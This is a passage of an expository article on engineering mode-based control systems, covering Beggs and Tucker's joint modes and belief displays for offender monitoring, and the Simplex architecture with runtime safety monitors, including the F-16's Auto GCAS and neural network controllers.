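The four basic modes form a solid with 15 modes. Only nine of these can occur, because each car has just three modes of its own. For example, the pair cannot be in a joint mode made only of "both on the straight" and "both on the curve", because if both of those have positive scores, the two mixed combinations do as well.

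Beggs and Tucker then add a chicane, a narrow passage on the straight where the cars can collide. They plot the first car's position horizontally and the second car's vertically, so one point represents both cars. The positions where both cars are in the passage form a forbidden square. Neither car can reverse, so the point can only move right or up. A barrier below and to the left of the square is therefore enough to keep it out.

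The barrier consists of a new wait mode for each car, which stops the car just before the passage until the other has gone through. If both arrive at nearly the same time, both stop, and timers restart them, the second car first. Only the combination with both cars on the straight has to change, since a car on the curve has already left the passage. The wait modes form a second solid that touches the first at the point for "both on the straight". The system now has 29 modes.

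None of them covers the forbidden square, and Beggs and Tucker admit that they "have been rather careless" about this. If both cars entered the passage together, the software would treat them as driving normally on the straight, and they would probably crash. The barrier is supposed to prevent this, but Beggs and Tucker cite the saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy.

The gap is easy to miss because the design appears to satisfy the completeness principle. Every pair of positions belongs to some mode, although the pairs in the forbidden square belong to the wrong one. The design would therefore pass the coverage check described for the cruise control. A mode that stopped both cars in the passage would be an obvious addition, though it might come too late to prevent a crash.

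The 2018 version of the race had a similar gap. The first car chooses between two modes as it approaches the passage. It races through if the other car is at least two metres past the end, or so far behind that it could not catch up in time even at top speed. Otherwise the first car gives way. It brakes to a halt, checks the other car's position every second, and sets off when the other has passed or after 30 seconds. The second car has no time limit on its wait, so the two cannot set off together after waiting for each other. The two-metre margin allows for position errors of one metre.

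To verify this plan, Beggs and Tucker gave each manoeuvre a starting condition, a set of orders and a finishing condition. Whenever one manoeuvre ends, the starting condition of at least one permitted next manoeuvre must hold, and every possible chain of manoeuvres must reach the finish. The plan passed, but it assumed nothing on the cars would break. If the second car broke down in the passage, the first could set off after 30 seconds and hit it. Beggs and Tucker remark that leaving out such failures was "not the best way to design a safety critical system".

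### An ordinary state graph

Engineers could write the controller for one car as a finite state machine with three states: straight, joint and curve. One guard would be "past 0.4 of the track" and the other "at 0.625 or beyond". The joint state could contain the same speed formula. An ordinary state graph can therefore express everything the geometry expresses for this car.

In the example of the children and the ball, a state graph would need 13 states and many arrows, and it would jump from one state to another. In the geometric model, all 13 modes follow from five basic modes and a statement of which ones can overlap. The figure also determines which transitions are possible, and nearby situations usually appear close together in it. A state graph does not show how near the system is to its next transition unless the designer adds that information.

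In the cruise-control table, overlaps between guards were errors for the designer to remove, but Beggs and Tucker expect them because measurements are inexact and several modes may suit the same situation. In their approach, an overlap becomes a joint mode, and the software uses the scores to help choose what to do next.

Engineers already use state graphs called hybrid automata to model hybrid systems. Beggs and Tucker see their model as a way to start a design by classifying the machine's physical behaviour. Engineers can then use whatever method suits each mode, including a hybrid automaton or a neural network. Engineers can verify hybrid automata with established tools such as KeYmaera, but Beggs and Tucker describe no tool for their model and leave the link to formal proofs of correctness for later work.

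### What joint modes cost

The clearest benefit of joint modes is time to prepare. A car can find out what is on its left before steering there, while keeping the data it already has. Keeping each mode's software separate can also prevent faults, with or without joint modes. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket failed after a function useful only before lift-off kept running in flight. The function produced a number too large for the software to store, and the guidance units shut down. Beggs and Tucker suggest that dividing the flight into modes might have made it easier to leave software out of phases that did not need it.

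Ten basic modes that all overlap give 1,023 modes, each of which needs an algorithm. Even four overlapping basic modes allow 100 transitions to larger or smaller modes, each of which needs a map. The consistency rules let a designer write only the 56 maps that add or drop a single basic mode and combine them to make the rest.

Designers can limit the growth by keeping independent parts of a system separate, such as a car's engine and its passenger heating, and by splitting a mode only where they need more detail. The 2014 paper describes a racing team that divides its ordinary driving mode into dry and wet versions without having to change any other mode. The team keeps the original mode as a compromise for when the software cannot reliably determine which version applies.

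A joint algorithm may also be harder to write than two separate ones. The racing car averages two speeds, but averaging does not work in general. For example, averaging a swerve to the left of a child with a swerve to the right would send the car straight at the child. A car can brake and steer at the same time, but both use the grip of the same tyres, so the software cannot calculate them independently.

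Beggs and Tucker do not give a general method for choosing scores and thresholds, and they call the comfort and panic levels subjective. The racing car avoids most of this difficulty because its scores depend only on distance. A score for "the engine is overheating" is harder to define because it could measure how likely a fault is, how serious it would be, or how soon someone should repair it. A small chance of an immediate collision and a certain fault that can wait until next week could receive the same score but require very different responses.

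The scores are also only relative, because they must add up to 1. If the risk of a collision rises, the engine's score may fall even though the engine is just as hot. More seriously, the scores cannot show that no mode fits the situation. The 2014 model could show this because it rated each mode separately against a minimum level. If every mode fell below the minimum, the software treated this as a sign of something its designers had not foreseen. It could then choose the best of the poor options, use cautious orders and warn a person.

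The 2014 model also covered modes that unexpectedly seem to apply together. In its example, a military aircraft detects a plane that may be hostile or civilian, and no joint mode connects the two. The software could act on the likelier mode and perhaps fire, or adopt that mode under orders not to fire. It could also favour "civilian" whenever that remained plausible, or combine cautious orders from both design teams by taking evasive action without firing. In the 2022 model, the belief function must produce a point inside the figure, so a designer has to settle such cases in advance.

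A sound set of modes does not guarantee that the system is safe. The mathematical conditions concern how modes fit together, and Beggs and Tucker require some of them only "to a reasonable extent". They do not prove that the car stays on the track or that two cars never meet in the passage. Their 2014 sketch of a racing car had modes for leaving the track and for faulty instruments, but the 2022 car has neither. If its position sensor stuck at 0.3 of the track, the car would stay in straight mode at 120 km/h, with a straight score of 1, until it left the road.

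In a 2021 preprint with the same title as the 2022 paper, Beggs and Tucker said they had chosen a simple car partly to suggest how the example could scale up. In the published version, they call it a toy example that is not meant to be practical. The second description is more accurate, since the papers include no trials on a real vehicle or comparison with a controller that lacks joint modes.

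## Showing people what a system is about to do: monitoring an offender

The racing car uses its scores to control itself. In *The dynamics of belief*, published in *Formal Aspects of Computing* in 2026, Beggs and Tucker use the same kind of scores to show people what a system is doing. A screen shows the scores as a point in the figure of modes, and the point moves as new data arrive. They claim that this display gives "the current behaviour of the system – at least its intentions and its capabilities".

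A mode's objective is the system's intention while that mode is active, and the mode's sensors and actuators limit the system's capability. The design sets both, so a person who knows the active mode can look them up. Behaviour also depends on the world, so the mode alone doesn't determine it. The delivery robot, for example, slid backwards on ice while in travel mode. Conditions in the world can also reduce capability, so the design sets only an upper limit on it.

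### One evening in the triangle

Beggs and Tucker imagine a person sentenced for a crime committed under the influence of alcohol. A monitoring system measures the offender's blood alcohol and distance from home. It converts each measurement into a reading from 0 to 1. Readings up to 1/4 are acceptable, and readings of 3/4 or more are a problem. The gap between them allows for faulty devices and for differences in how people metabolise alcohol. It also leaves time to warn the offender before the system alerts anyone else.

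The corners of a triangle stand for "no problem", "alcohol problem" and "location problem". The interior is a joint mode in which the system monitors the offender and sends warnings. At the alcohol corner, the system asks the offender to see a counsellor, and at the location corner it asks them to see a probation officer. The line between those two corners stands for both problems together, where the system calls the police because an incident may occur.

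Beggs and Tucker draw the conversion from readings to scores instead of giving a formula, but a simple one fits their description. For a reading *x*, let the level of concern be 0 up to 1/4, 1 from 3/4 upwards, and 2*x* − 0.5 in between. If *A* is the concern about alcohol and *L* the concern about location, then

no-problem score = 1 − max(*A*, *L*)

and the alcohol and location scores share the remainder in the proportion *A* : *L*. Suppose the system sends its warning when the no-problem score falls below 0.5.

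| Time | Alcohol reading | Location reading | No-problem score | Alcohol score | Location score | Who is alerted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| 20:00 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | Nobody |
| 21:00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.29 | Offender |
| 22:00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Counsellor |
| 23:00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Police |

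At six o'clock the offender is at home and sober. By eight, a few drinks have moved the point along the side of the triangle towards the alcohol corner. By nine the offender is in a bar some distance away, the point is inside the triangle, and the warning arrives. Going home and not drinking any more would move the point back towards "no problem", although blood alcohol falls slowly. Instead the offender orders another round and later leaves the permitted area.

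In the ten o'clock row, the point is already on the line that stands for both problems, although a location reading of 0.50 is not yet a problem. If the software called the police whenever the point touched that line, it would call them an hour early. The designers therefore need another threshold on the line. With this formula, that threshold is the midpoint.

### What the point adds to a label

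The point also shows how near the next transition is and which one is likely, whereas a label such as "monitoring" could stay on the screen from the first drink until the system alerted the counsellor. At 21:00 the alcohol score is higher than the location score, so the system is more likely to contact the counsellor next than the probation officer. The no-problem score has fallen by 0.4 in an hour, and at that rate it would reach zero at 21:45.

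Beggs, Tucker and Wang (2024), in *On human-centred security*, note that the moving point allows "at least a guess" about what comes next, while a state graph does not, because it shows the whole interior as a single dot. The guess depends on knowing where the thresholds are. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that a display show the current mode, its goals, how the system works in that mode, and the conditions for changing to another. The point alone doesn't show those conditions, so the designer also has to draw the thresholds.

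For only two readings, a pair of bars marked at 1/4 and 3/4 would serve the same purpose as the geometric display and keep more detail. The display puts its point in the same place for alcohol readings of 0.8 and 1.0, for example. Beggs and Tucker deliberately leave out some details, such as whether the offender is reading or sleeping, partly for privacy. A geometric display is more useful when dozens of observations are combined into a few scores, as when a hospital assesses a patient.

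### Thresholds as policy

In the hospital example, the corners of the triangle are arrival, admission and discharge. Staff work through a branching list of questions and tests. Each step has its own three scores, and the point moves away from arrival as the examination proceeds. The hospital might admit a patient once the admission score reaches 0.8 on a quiet day, but require 0.95 on a very busy one. Medical staff make the final decision, using the formulas only as advice.

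Suppose successive tests give a patient admission scores of 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.96. On a quiet day the patient gets a bed after the third test, and on a busy day after the fifth, although the illness and the path through the triangle are the same. The higher threshold keeps beds free for clearer cases, but it requires two more tests when staff have the least time, and a patient whose score stops at 0.90 never reaches it. The hospital's managers have to decide whether this trade-off is fair, because no measurement of the patient can settle it. A display that omitted the threshold would hide their decision.

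The evidence is mixed on whether real hospitals behave like this. *The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department* (Blom, Jonsson and colleagues, 2014) analysed two years of emergency visits to a hospital in Helsingborg, Sweden, and found that patients were less likely to be admitted when more of its beds were full. *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department* found no such decrease in data from two hospitals. The Swedish result doesn't prove that doctors raised their threshold for admission, because the patients who come on busy days may differ from those who come on other days. If the hospital wrote its threshold down, anyone could check whether it changed as beds filled.

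Beggs and Tucker's third example, a court case, uses hysteresis. A behaviour score helps determine whether a convicted person is in jail or on probation, and the threshold for leaving jail is higher than the threshold for being sent back. If these thresholds were 0.7 and 0.3, two people who both scored 0.5 could be treated differently because of their earlier behaviour, with one in jail and the other on probation. It is up to legislators to decide whether that is just.

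### Limiting what a mode can know and do

Designers limit what information the system can get and what it can do in a mode by choosing which oracles that mode may use to reach sensors, databases and actuators. The offender's monitoring mode needs the alcohol sensor, the location tag and a way to send a warning. It does not need a channel to the police, and without one, a fault in that mode cannot summon them. A person who knows which mode is active therefore knows some things the system cannot do.

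The 2024 security paper applies this to WannaCry, malicious software that encrypted data on computers in British hospitals and elsewhere in 2017. In the design that Beggs and colleagues propose, most modes would have no command for encrypting or deleting data in bulk, and no codes for obtaining one. The software would probably have to switch modes several times before it could do harm, and a person or a supervising program could notice these switches on the display. A separate system would also count each mode's calls to outside services and raise an alarm if there were too many.

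WannaCry relied on a flaw that let attackers make a computer run data as code. Such a low-level attack could bypass a list of permitted operations, so the operating system or the hardware would have to enforce the list. Beggs and colleagues recognise this danger and propose that modes share no memory while they run. They also accept that only case studies can show whether the advantages are real.

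The limits also have a drawback, because a system that measures only alcohol and location will not detect that the offender has collapsed at home.

### When the display misleads

Beggs and Tucker require the display to be faithful, meaning that it shows how the system actually works and conceals nothing important. They contrast it with a progress bar, which only estimates how long a task will take. The point on their display shows the assessment the software is using, so an observer who sees it near "no problem" can be sure that the software is not about to intervene.

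That holds only if the software uses the displayed scores to make its decisions. If engineers added the triangle to an existing system and calculated its scores separately, the software could call the police while the point was still near the safe corner.

In real monitoring, people also make many of the decisions. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Same Data Differently*, interviewed 26 people under electronic supervision in China and 12 supervising officials. The officials often overlooked brief boundary crossings and short delays. Those under supervision rarely saw this tolerance, and many thought the system was rigid and automatic. Some stood near the edge of their permitted area to find out where the boundary really was. A display of the software's scores would not have shown them what the officials were likely to do.

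An accurate display can still be late. *Monitoring and Intervention* (2017), which contains an earlier model of alcohol monitoring, considers a device that takes hourly readings but uploads them only at 7:00, 15:00 and 23:00. With that device, on the evening described above, the point would have stayed at "no problem" until 23:00 and then jumped to the police line. There can be further delays after the data arrive. In England and Wales, the company that monitors tagged people does not have to give officials details of a breach until 29 to 53 hours after it occurs, according to *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

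A precise score can still be wrong. Errors in satellite positioning had made some of Meng and colleagues' interviewees appear to be outside their boundary. Breath tests for alcohol can also be inaccurate, because they usually assume that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. *Monitoring and Intervention* gives a range of 1,700 to 2,400, so a result of 0.020% could mean anything from about 0.016% to 0.023%. The 2017 model allows for this with an amber band around the legal limit, and has a fourth status, "absent", for when there is no reading.

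The triangle cannot show a missing reading, because its three scores must add up to 1. This matters in practice. The National Audit Office reports that in March 2026 the British prison service was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which its records showed an active tagging order but no tag. In some of them, someone had forgotten to close the order.

Beggs and Tucker offer a second number for confidence in the whole set of options. The display shows it as a percentage and a colour. In their example, 95% is green, 85% is orange and 65% is red. A low value means the set may be incomplete. A designer could also lower this number when a tag stops reporting.

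The second number comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a theory of evidence in which belief in "*a* or *b*" can be greater than the beliefs in *a* and *b* added together. The plausibility of an option is the total belief minus the belief in the alternatives to it. Beggs and Tucker place the point by dividing each option's plausibility by the sum of all the plausibilities.

This method can give the same picture for very different evidence. Suppose the evidence proves that the offender has either an alcohol problem or a location problem, but doesn't indicate which. The belief in each alone is 0, so each has a plausibility of 1 − 0 = 1, and both scores are 0.5. Now suppose the evidence supports each problem with a belief of 0.5. Both plausibilities are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the scores are again 0.5. In both cases, the point is at the midpoint of the line, with a green 100% beside it. In the table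 of the evening's readings, the same point meant that both problems were present and that the system should call the police.

Larger sets of modes are also hard to draw. If *n* basic modes can all overlap, the figure needs *n* − 1 dimensions, so five modes need four. Even the solid for four modes loses its depth on a flat screen, where points with different scores can coincide. Designers could show the scores as bars, but this would lose the geometry. They could also group modes into a hierarchy and display only the top level. Beggs and Tucker give the example of a court, which is one mode for a police officer but many for the people who run it. An observer who sees only the top level would miss the transitions inside each group.

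### Evidence from users

Beggs and Tucker do not report testing their display with users, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. In a useful test, researchers would show some people the triangle and others two marked bars, include some faulty readings, and ask everyone whom the system will alert next.

The nearest evidence comes from a driving study, *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which put 48 drivers in a simulator where the car sometimes failed to detect a hazard and gave no warning. Drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, both, or neither. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while showing the planned path increased their trust most. The moving point is more like the planned path than the boxes, so it may mainly increase trust, which is a doubtful benefit when the car has missed a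 hazard.

Displays of confidence have had mixed results. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 26 people cross a virtual street in front of a driverless car. The car signalled that it would stop and, in some trials, showed its confidence as 90% or 20%. Participants preferred the percentage to a hint of the car's confidence in the way it braked. But the car stopped in every trial, so the experiment could not show whether the number would help anyone avoid a car that kept going.

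*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) tested an interface that showed the limits of a car's automation. It improved drivers' awareness of the mode and raised their trust, though the effects depended on the context. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes two earlier studies, one in which a simple symbol for the car's uncertainty increased trust and another in which abstract bars reduced it. The drivers who saw the bars also took control sooner, which may be the better outcome when the automation's uncertainty is high.

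## Handing over from an untrusted controller to a proven one

A display of low confidence helps only if the driver takes over in time, whereas the Simplex architecture switches controllers automatically. It combines a capable controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simple fallback controller that they can, and a monitor that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

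Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the design in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral work Sha supervised, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's paper, Foo reports its main conclusion that a system's reliability depends more on a simple and dependable core than on how much its alternative versions differ from each other.

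Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast but unproven program sorts a list, and if a checker finds the result wrong, a slow, proven program sorts it again. A vehicle can't repeat a failed attempt, so its monitor has to switch to the proven controller while that controller can still recover.

### Braking for a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving straight at a wall at *v* = 10 m/s. The capable controller can accelerate it at up to *a* = 2 m/s², and the simple controller only brakes, at *b* = 5 m/s². The monitor checks the speed and distance every *T* = 0.1 seconds.

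Braking from 10 m/s takes *v*²/2*b* = 10 metres. A monitor that allowed the vehicle to come that close before switching could be too late, because it cannot act between checks. It has to allow for the worst that the capable controller could do before the next one:

1. Full acceleration for 0.1 seconds raises the speed to *v* + *aT* = 10.2 m/s.
2. Meanwhile, the vehicle travels *vT* + *aT*²/2 = 1.01 metres.
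3. Braking from 10.2 m/s then takes 10.2²/10 = 10.40 metres.
4. The total is 11.41 metres.

If the vehicle is closer than this distance at a check, the monitor must switch to the brakes. At 11.5 metres, the capable controller can keep control for another 0.1 seconds. Even if it accelerates fully during that time, the vehicle would be 10.49 metres from the wall, moving at 10.2 m/s, and braking would stop it about 9 centimetres short.

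The margin beyond the 10 metres of braking simplifies to (1 + *a*/*b*)(*vT* + *aT*²/2), so every metre the vehicle can cover between checks adds 1.4 metres to the margin.

| Time between checks (s) | Possible speed at next check (m/s) | Distance covered by then (m) | Braking distance (m) | Must switch at (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.02 | 0.10 | 10.04 | 10.14 |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.01 | 10.40 | 11.41 |
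| 0.5 | 11 | 5.25 | 12.10 | 17.35 |
| 1 | 12 | 11.00 | 14.40 | 25.40 |

Slow brakes add to the distance as well. A delay of 0.2 seconds before they take effect would require about two more metres.

The monitor can wait longer before handing over if it checks each command first. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that calculates where a proposed command would take the system and accepts the command only if the result is safe. A command to hold 10 m/s for the next 0.1 seconds needs only 11 metres, one to travel during that interval and ten to brake.

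### States from which the system can recover

The vehicle's state is its distance *d* from the wall and its speed *v*. A state is admissible if the vehicle has not hit the wall, but an admissible state is not necessarily safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is undamaged, but braking at 5 m/s², it would need 200 metres to stop. The recoverable states are those with *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*, where *b* is the braking deceleration.

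*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the general definition of the recoverable set *R*, which is a set of admissible states that the system never leaves while the simple controller is in charge. The monitor lets the capable controller act only if every state it could reach before the next check is in *R*. A system that starts in *R* then stays there, because either controller keeps it inside until the next check. The argument doesn't depend on how the capable controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

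For the vehicle, the set follows from one line of algebra. For many other machines, engineers look for a quantity that behaves like stored energy and always falls while the simple controller acts. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px*. Here *x* lists the state variables, measured from the point where the system should settle, and *P* is a matrix of fixed numbers. The states with *V* < 1 form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. A state inside it can't leave, because *V* would have to rise. Engineers must also scale *P* so that the ellipsoid contains no inadmissible state.

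Such a quantity is usually hard to find for a complicated machine. Other methods divide the range of each variable into a grid and work through the combinations. With 50 values per variable, the vehicle's two variables give 2,500 combinations. An aircraft needs twelve variables for its position, orientation and their rates of change, which give about 2.4 × 10²⁰ combinations. Hobbs and colleagues add that the sets engineers obtain may be far smaller than the true recoverable set.

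The alternative is to test one state at a time while the machine runs. The monitor simulates the simple controller from the state that the proposed command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated path stays admissible and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft circling clear of obstacles. This method needs one short simulation per check instead of a map of every state, and it can account for an obstacle that has just appeared. However, the prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated path gets longer.

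*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* deals with uncertainty by calculating all the positions a vehicle could reach in the next few moments. If this region touches an obstacle or another vehicle's region, the monitor switches to the proven controller.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works this way, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. Pilots can faint in hard turns, become disoriented, or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, 75% of F-16 pilot deaths occur when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and it entered service in 2014.

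The system continuously compares a predicted flight path with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, according to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The requirements listed by Hobbs and colleagues specify that the system predicts the path of the recovery manoeuvre itself and adds a buffer to the terrain. The trigger is therefore the same as for the vehicle and the wall, with a pull-up in place of braking. Using a single fixed manoeuvre makes verification easier, and pilots recognise the manoeuvre from their training.

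In May 2016, a student pilot fainted during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted "recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student woke and began to pull up after the automatic manoeuvre had started.

A fighter's collision-avoidance system can take control from the pilot, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a setting with smaller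 buffers for low flying.

The designers also needed to know how long the system could wait before activating. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would scrape the ground. They concluded that an activation with less than 1.5 seconds left would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 45-degree dive at 200 m/s, an aircraft loses about 210 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. By the same measure, the vehicle approaching the wall switches with 0.14 seconds left.

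Tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in service. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Both counts may be incomplete. AFRL's is undated, and Lockheed Martin's figures match those on its own web page, which still describes installations planned for 2019 and 2020 as future events.

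These counts show that the system works in the situation it was built for. They do not include crashes it failed to prevent or unnecessary activations, so they can't show how well the designers balanced these two kinds of error. Other services have judged the system good enough to adopt. Israel is fitting it to its F-16s, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will install it on two more aircraft types, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

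### Neural networks behind a monitor

The design suits neural networks because engineers can rarely prove what a trained network will do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of it on two machines. On each, the network ran in one virtual computer, while the monitor and the simple controller ran in another on the same chip. A delay, crash or intrusion on the network's side should therefore leave the monitor and the simple controller working.

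The first machine balanced a pendulum upright on the end of a rotating arm. A small network with 769 adjustable numbers, trained in simulation, controlled the motor every 4 milliseconds, and the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. The monitor calculated *V* = *x*ᵀ*Px* from the angles and their rates of change. When *V* reached 1, a standard linear controller took over, and the network got control back only when *V* fell below 0.1. After a hard push, the network was failing to keep the pendulum upright when the monitor switched to the linear controller. The linear controller brought the pendulum back upright, and the network resumed control.

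This monitor switched only once the pendulum had left the ellipsoid, whereas the rule for the wall uses a prediction of the state at the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. To test this, they sampled states on the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and the linear controller recovered from all of them. That is good evidence for this pendulum, but sampling can miss a state from which the controller would fail.

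The second machine was a rover that drove through a corridor about 20 metres long. Its network received three distances from a laser scanner and set the speed and turn rate. Nobody had equations covering everything the rover might meet, so the monitor used three zones around the rover instead of a calculated recoverable set. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, one in the middle zone limited it to 1 m/s, and one in the inner zone stopped the rover.

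| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Drive at a wall at close to the top speed of 3 m/s | Rover stopped without a collision |
| Throw a cardboard box in front of the rover | Stop command within 100 milliseconds |
| Double the network's speed commands, to imitate an attack | Monitor limited the speed, and the rover finished the course |

The network's commands never exceeded 1 m/s in normal driving, so the two speed limits had no effect until the researchers interfered. The researchers describe individual demonstrations and give no success rate over many runs. The experiments show that the switching works on real hardware, but they don't measure how much safer it makes a network that often fails.

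*GURU* (2026) extends the pattern to larger systems by applying it at several levels of a hierarchy of learned agents. A rules engine acts as the monitor, and the fallback is a proven component, such as an algorithm for avoiding other aircraft. The fallback can be far less capable than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback only has to keep or restore safety; for example, a rover can stop to stay safe even if it never reaches the end of the corridor.

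### When to switch back

The simplest rule returns control to the capable controller as soon as the condition for switching no longer holds. For the vehicle, this happens almost at once. Suppose the brakes go on 11.41 metres from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle is 10.44 metres away and moving at 9.5 m/s, and at that speed the monitor doesn't have to switch until 10.37 metres. The capable controller regains control and may accelerate, so the brakes go on again at the next check. The vehicle still stops in time, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching back and forth like this can wear out equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

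A separate condition for release prevents this, just as hysteresis kept the delivery robot on its charger. The pendulum's two thresholds, 1 and 0.1, work this way. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. A person has to acknowledge the rover's stop before the network can drive again. Some software agents similarly revert to asking for human approval.

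Waiting for a person is safest when the cause of the trouble may still be present. A network that steered toward a wall because it misread the corridor will probably do so again if it resumes from the same place. However, if the monitor was just over-cautious, waiting wastes time.

### Faults that both controllers share

The proof of safety assumes that the monitor receives the true state. Suppose the vehicle's distance sensor overstates the distance by two metres. The monitor switches when the reading is 11.4 metres, but the wall is only 9.4 metres away, and the vehicle hits it at about 2.4 m/s. The simple controller works perfectly throughout, and the crash happens because, as with the Mars landers, correct logic acts on a wrong value.

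This risk would be lower if the untrusted controller shared no sensors with the monitor and the fallback. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's camera out of the safety decisions because laser distances are more dependable. But the network also steered by the laser distances, and the camera was used only to detect a code marking the end of the course, so an error in the laser data would mislead the network, the monitor and the fallback together. *GURU* describes the same concern in nuclear plants, where identical copies of a program contain identical faults, and the established defence is to use different designs.

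Auto GCAS depends on satellite positioning and a terrain database, according to AFRL. It checks that its components are still sending signals and that their data are plausible. If a supporting system has failed, it doesn't activate, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This puts "do no harm" first, but it also removes the protection, even if the pilot is unconscious. That is acceptable only because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft.

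Damage or bad conditions can also make the recoverable set wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine responds, so that the original design no longer works. If ice reduces the vehicle's braking from 5 m/s² to 2 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 25 metres. If the monitor still switched at 11.4 metres, the vehicle would hit the wall at more than 7 m/s.

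### Switching too early

Designing for the worst case can restrict the capable controller unnecessarily. If the engineers assume icy roads all year, the monitor must switch at 27 metres instead of 11.4, even on dry tarmac. The capable controller then loses more than 15 metres that it could have driven safely. Nesti and colleagues met this problem in their corridor, which was only about two metres wide. Full-size safety zones at the sides would have stopped the rover repeatedly for no reason, so the team made those zones smaller. They considered this safe because the network never commanded more than 1 m/s. The side zones therefore relied partly on the component they were supposed to guard against.

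The right amount of caution depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift, whose doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person in the way because a false alarm delays the lift by a few seconds. A false alarm from Auto GCAS in a fighter can ruin a mission and lead the pilot to switch the system off.

A monitor can also correct a command instead of replacing the controller. Suppose the vehicle is 11.2 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and the capable controller commands full acceleration. A Simplex monitor would apply the brakes. The filters that Hobbs and colleagues describe choose the safe command closest to the original. Here, they would cut the acceleration from 2 m/s² to about 1 m/s². Control changes more smoothly, but the calculation is harder, and an observer can no longer tell from a mode label which controller is responsible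 for the result.

### Combining models and learning

Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, make a broader case for mixed designs. They argue that engineers cannot write models complex enough for a machine that must cope with unpredictable surroundings, and that systems learned end to end are not explainable enough for critical uses. They recommend using each technique where it is strongest and trading some performance for trustworthiness. They also expect designers to rely less on proving a system correct in advance and more on checking it while it runs.

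The experiments with the pendulum and the rover support part of this argument. In each, an unproven network did a job while a small conventional program limited the damage it could do. But in Sifakis and Harel's design, neural networks usually interpret the sensor data, and a model-based component makes the decisions. A conventional monitor in such a system relies on a network's interpretation, so it cannot detect a pedestrian that the network has missed. The rover avoided this problem because a laser can measure the distance to a wall without a neural network.

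The disagreement with Simplex is therefore about where a proof is possible. Engineers can prove that a braking vehicle stops within ten metres, but not that a network has detected everything in the road. Sifakis and Harel conclude that only simulation and testing can realistically validate a whole system. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, likewise find that the reliability of combined designs remains an open problem. Choosing a safe fallback can also be difficult, since standing still is safe in an empty corridor but not always on a public road.

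## Driverless cars that must reach a safe stop

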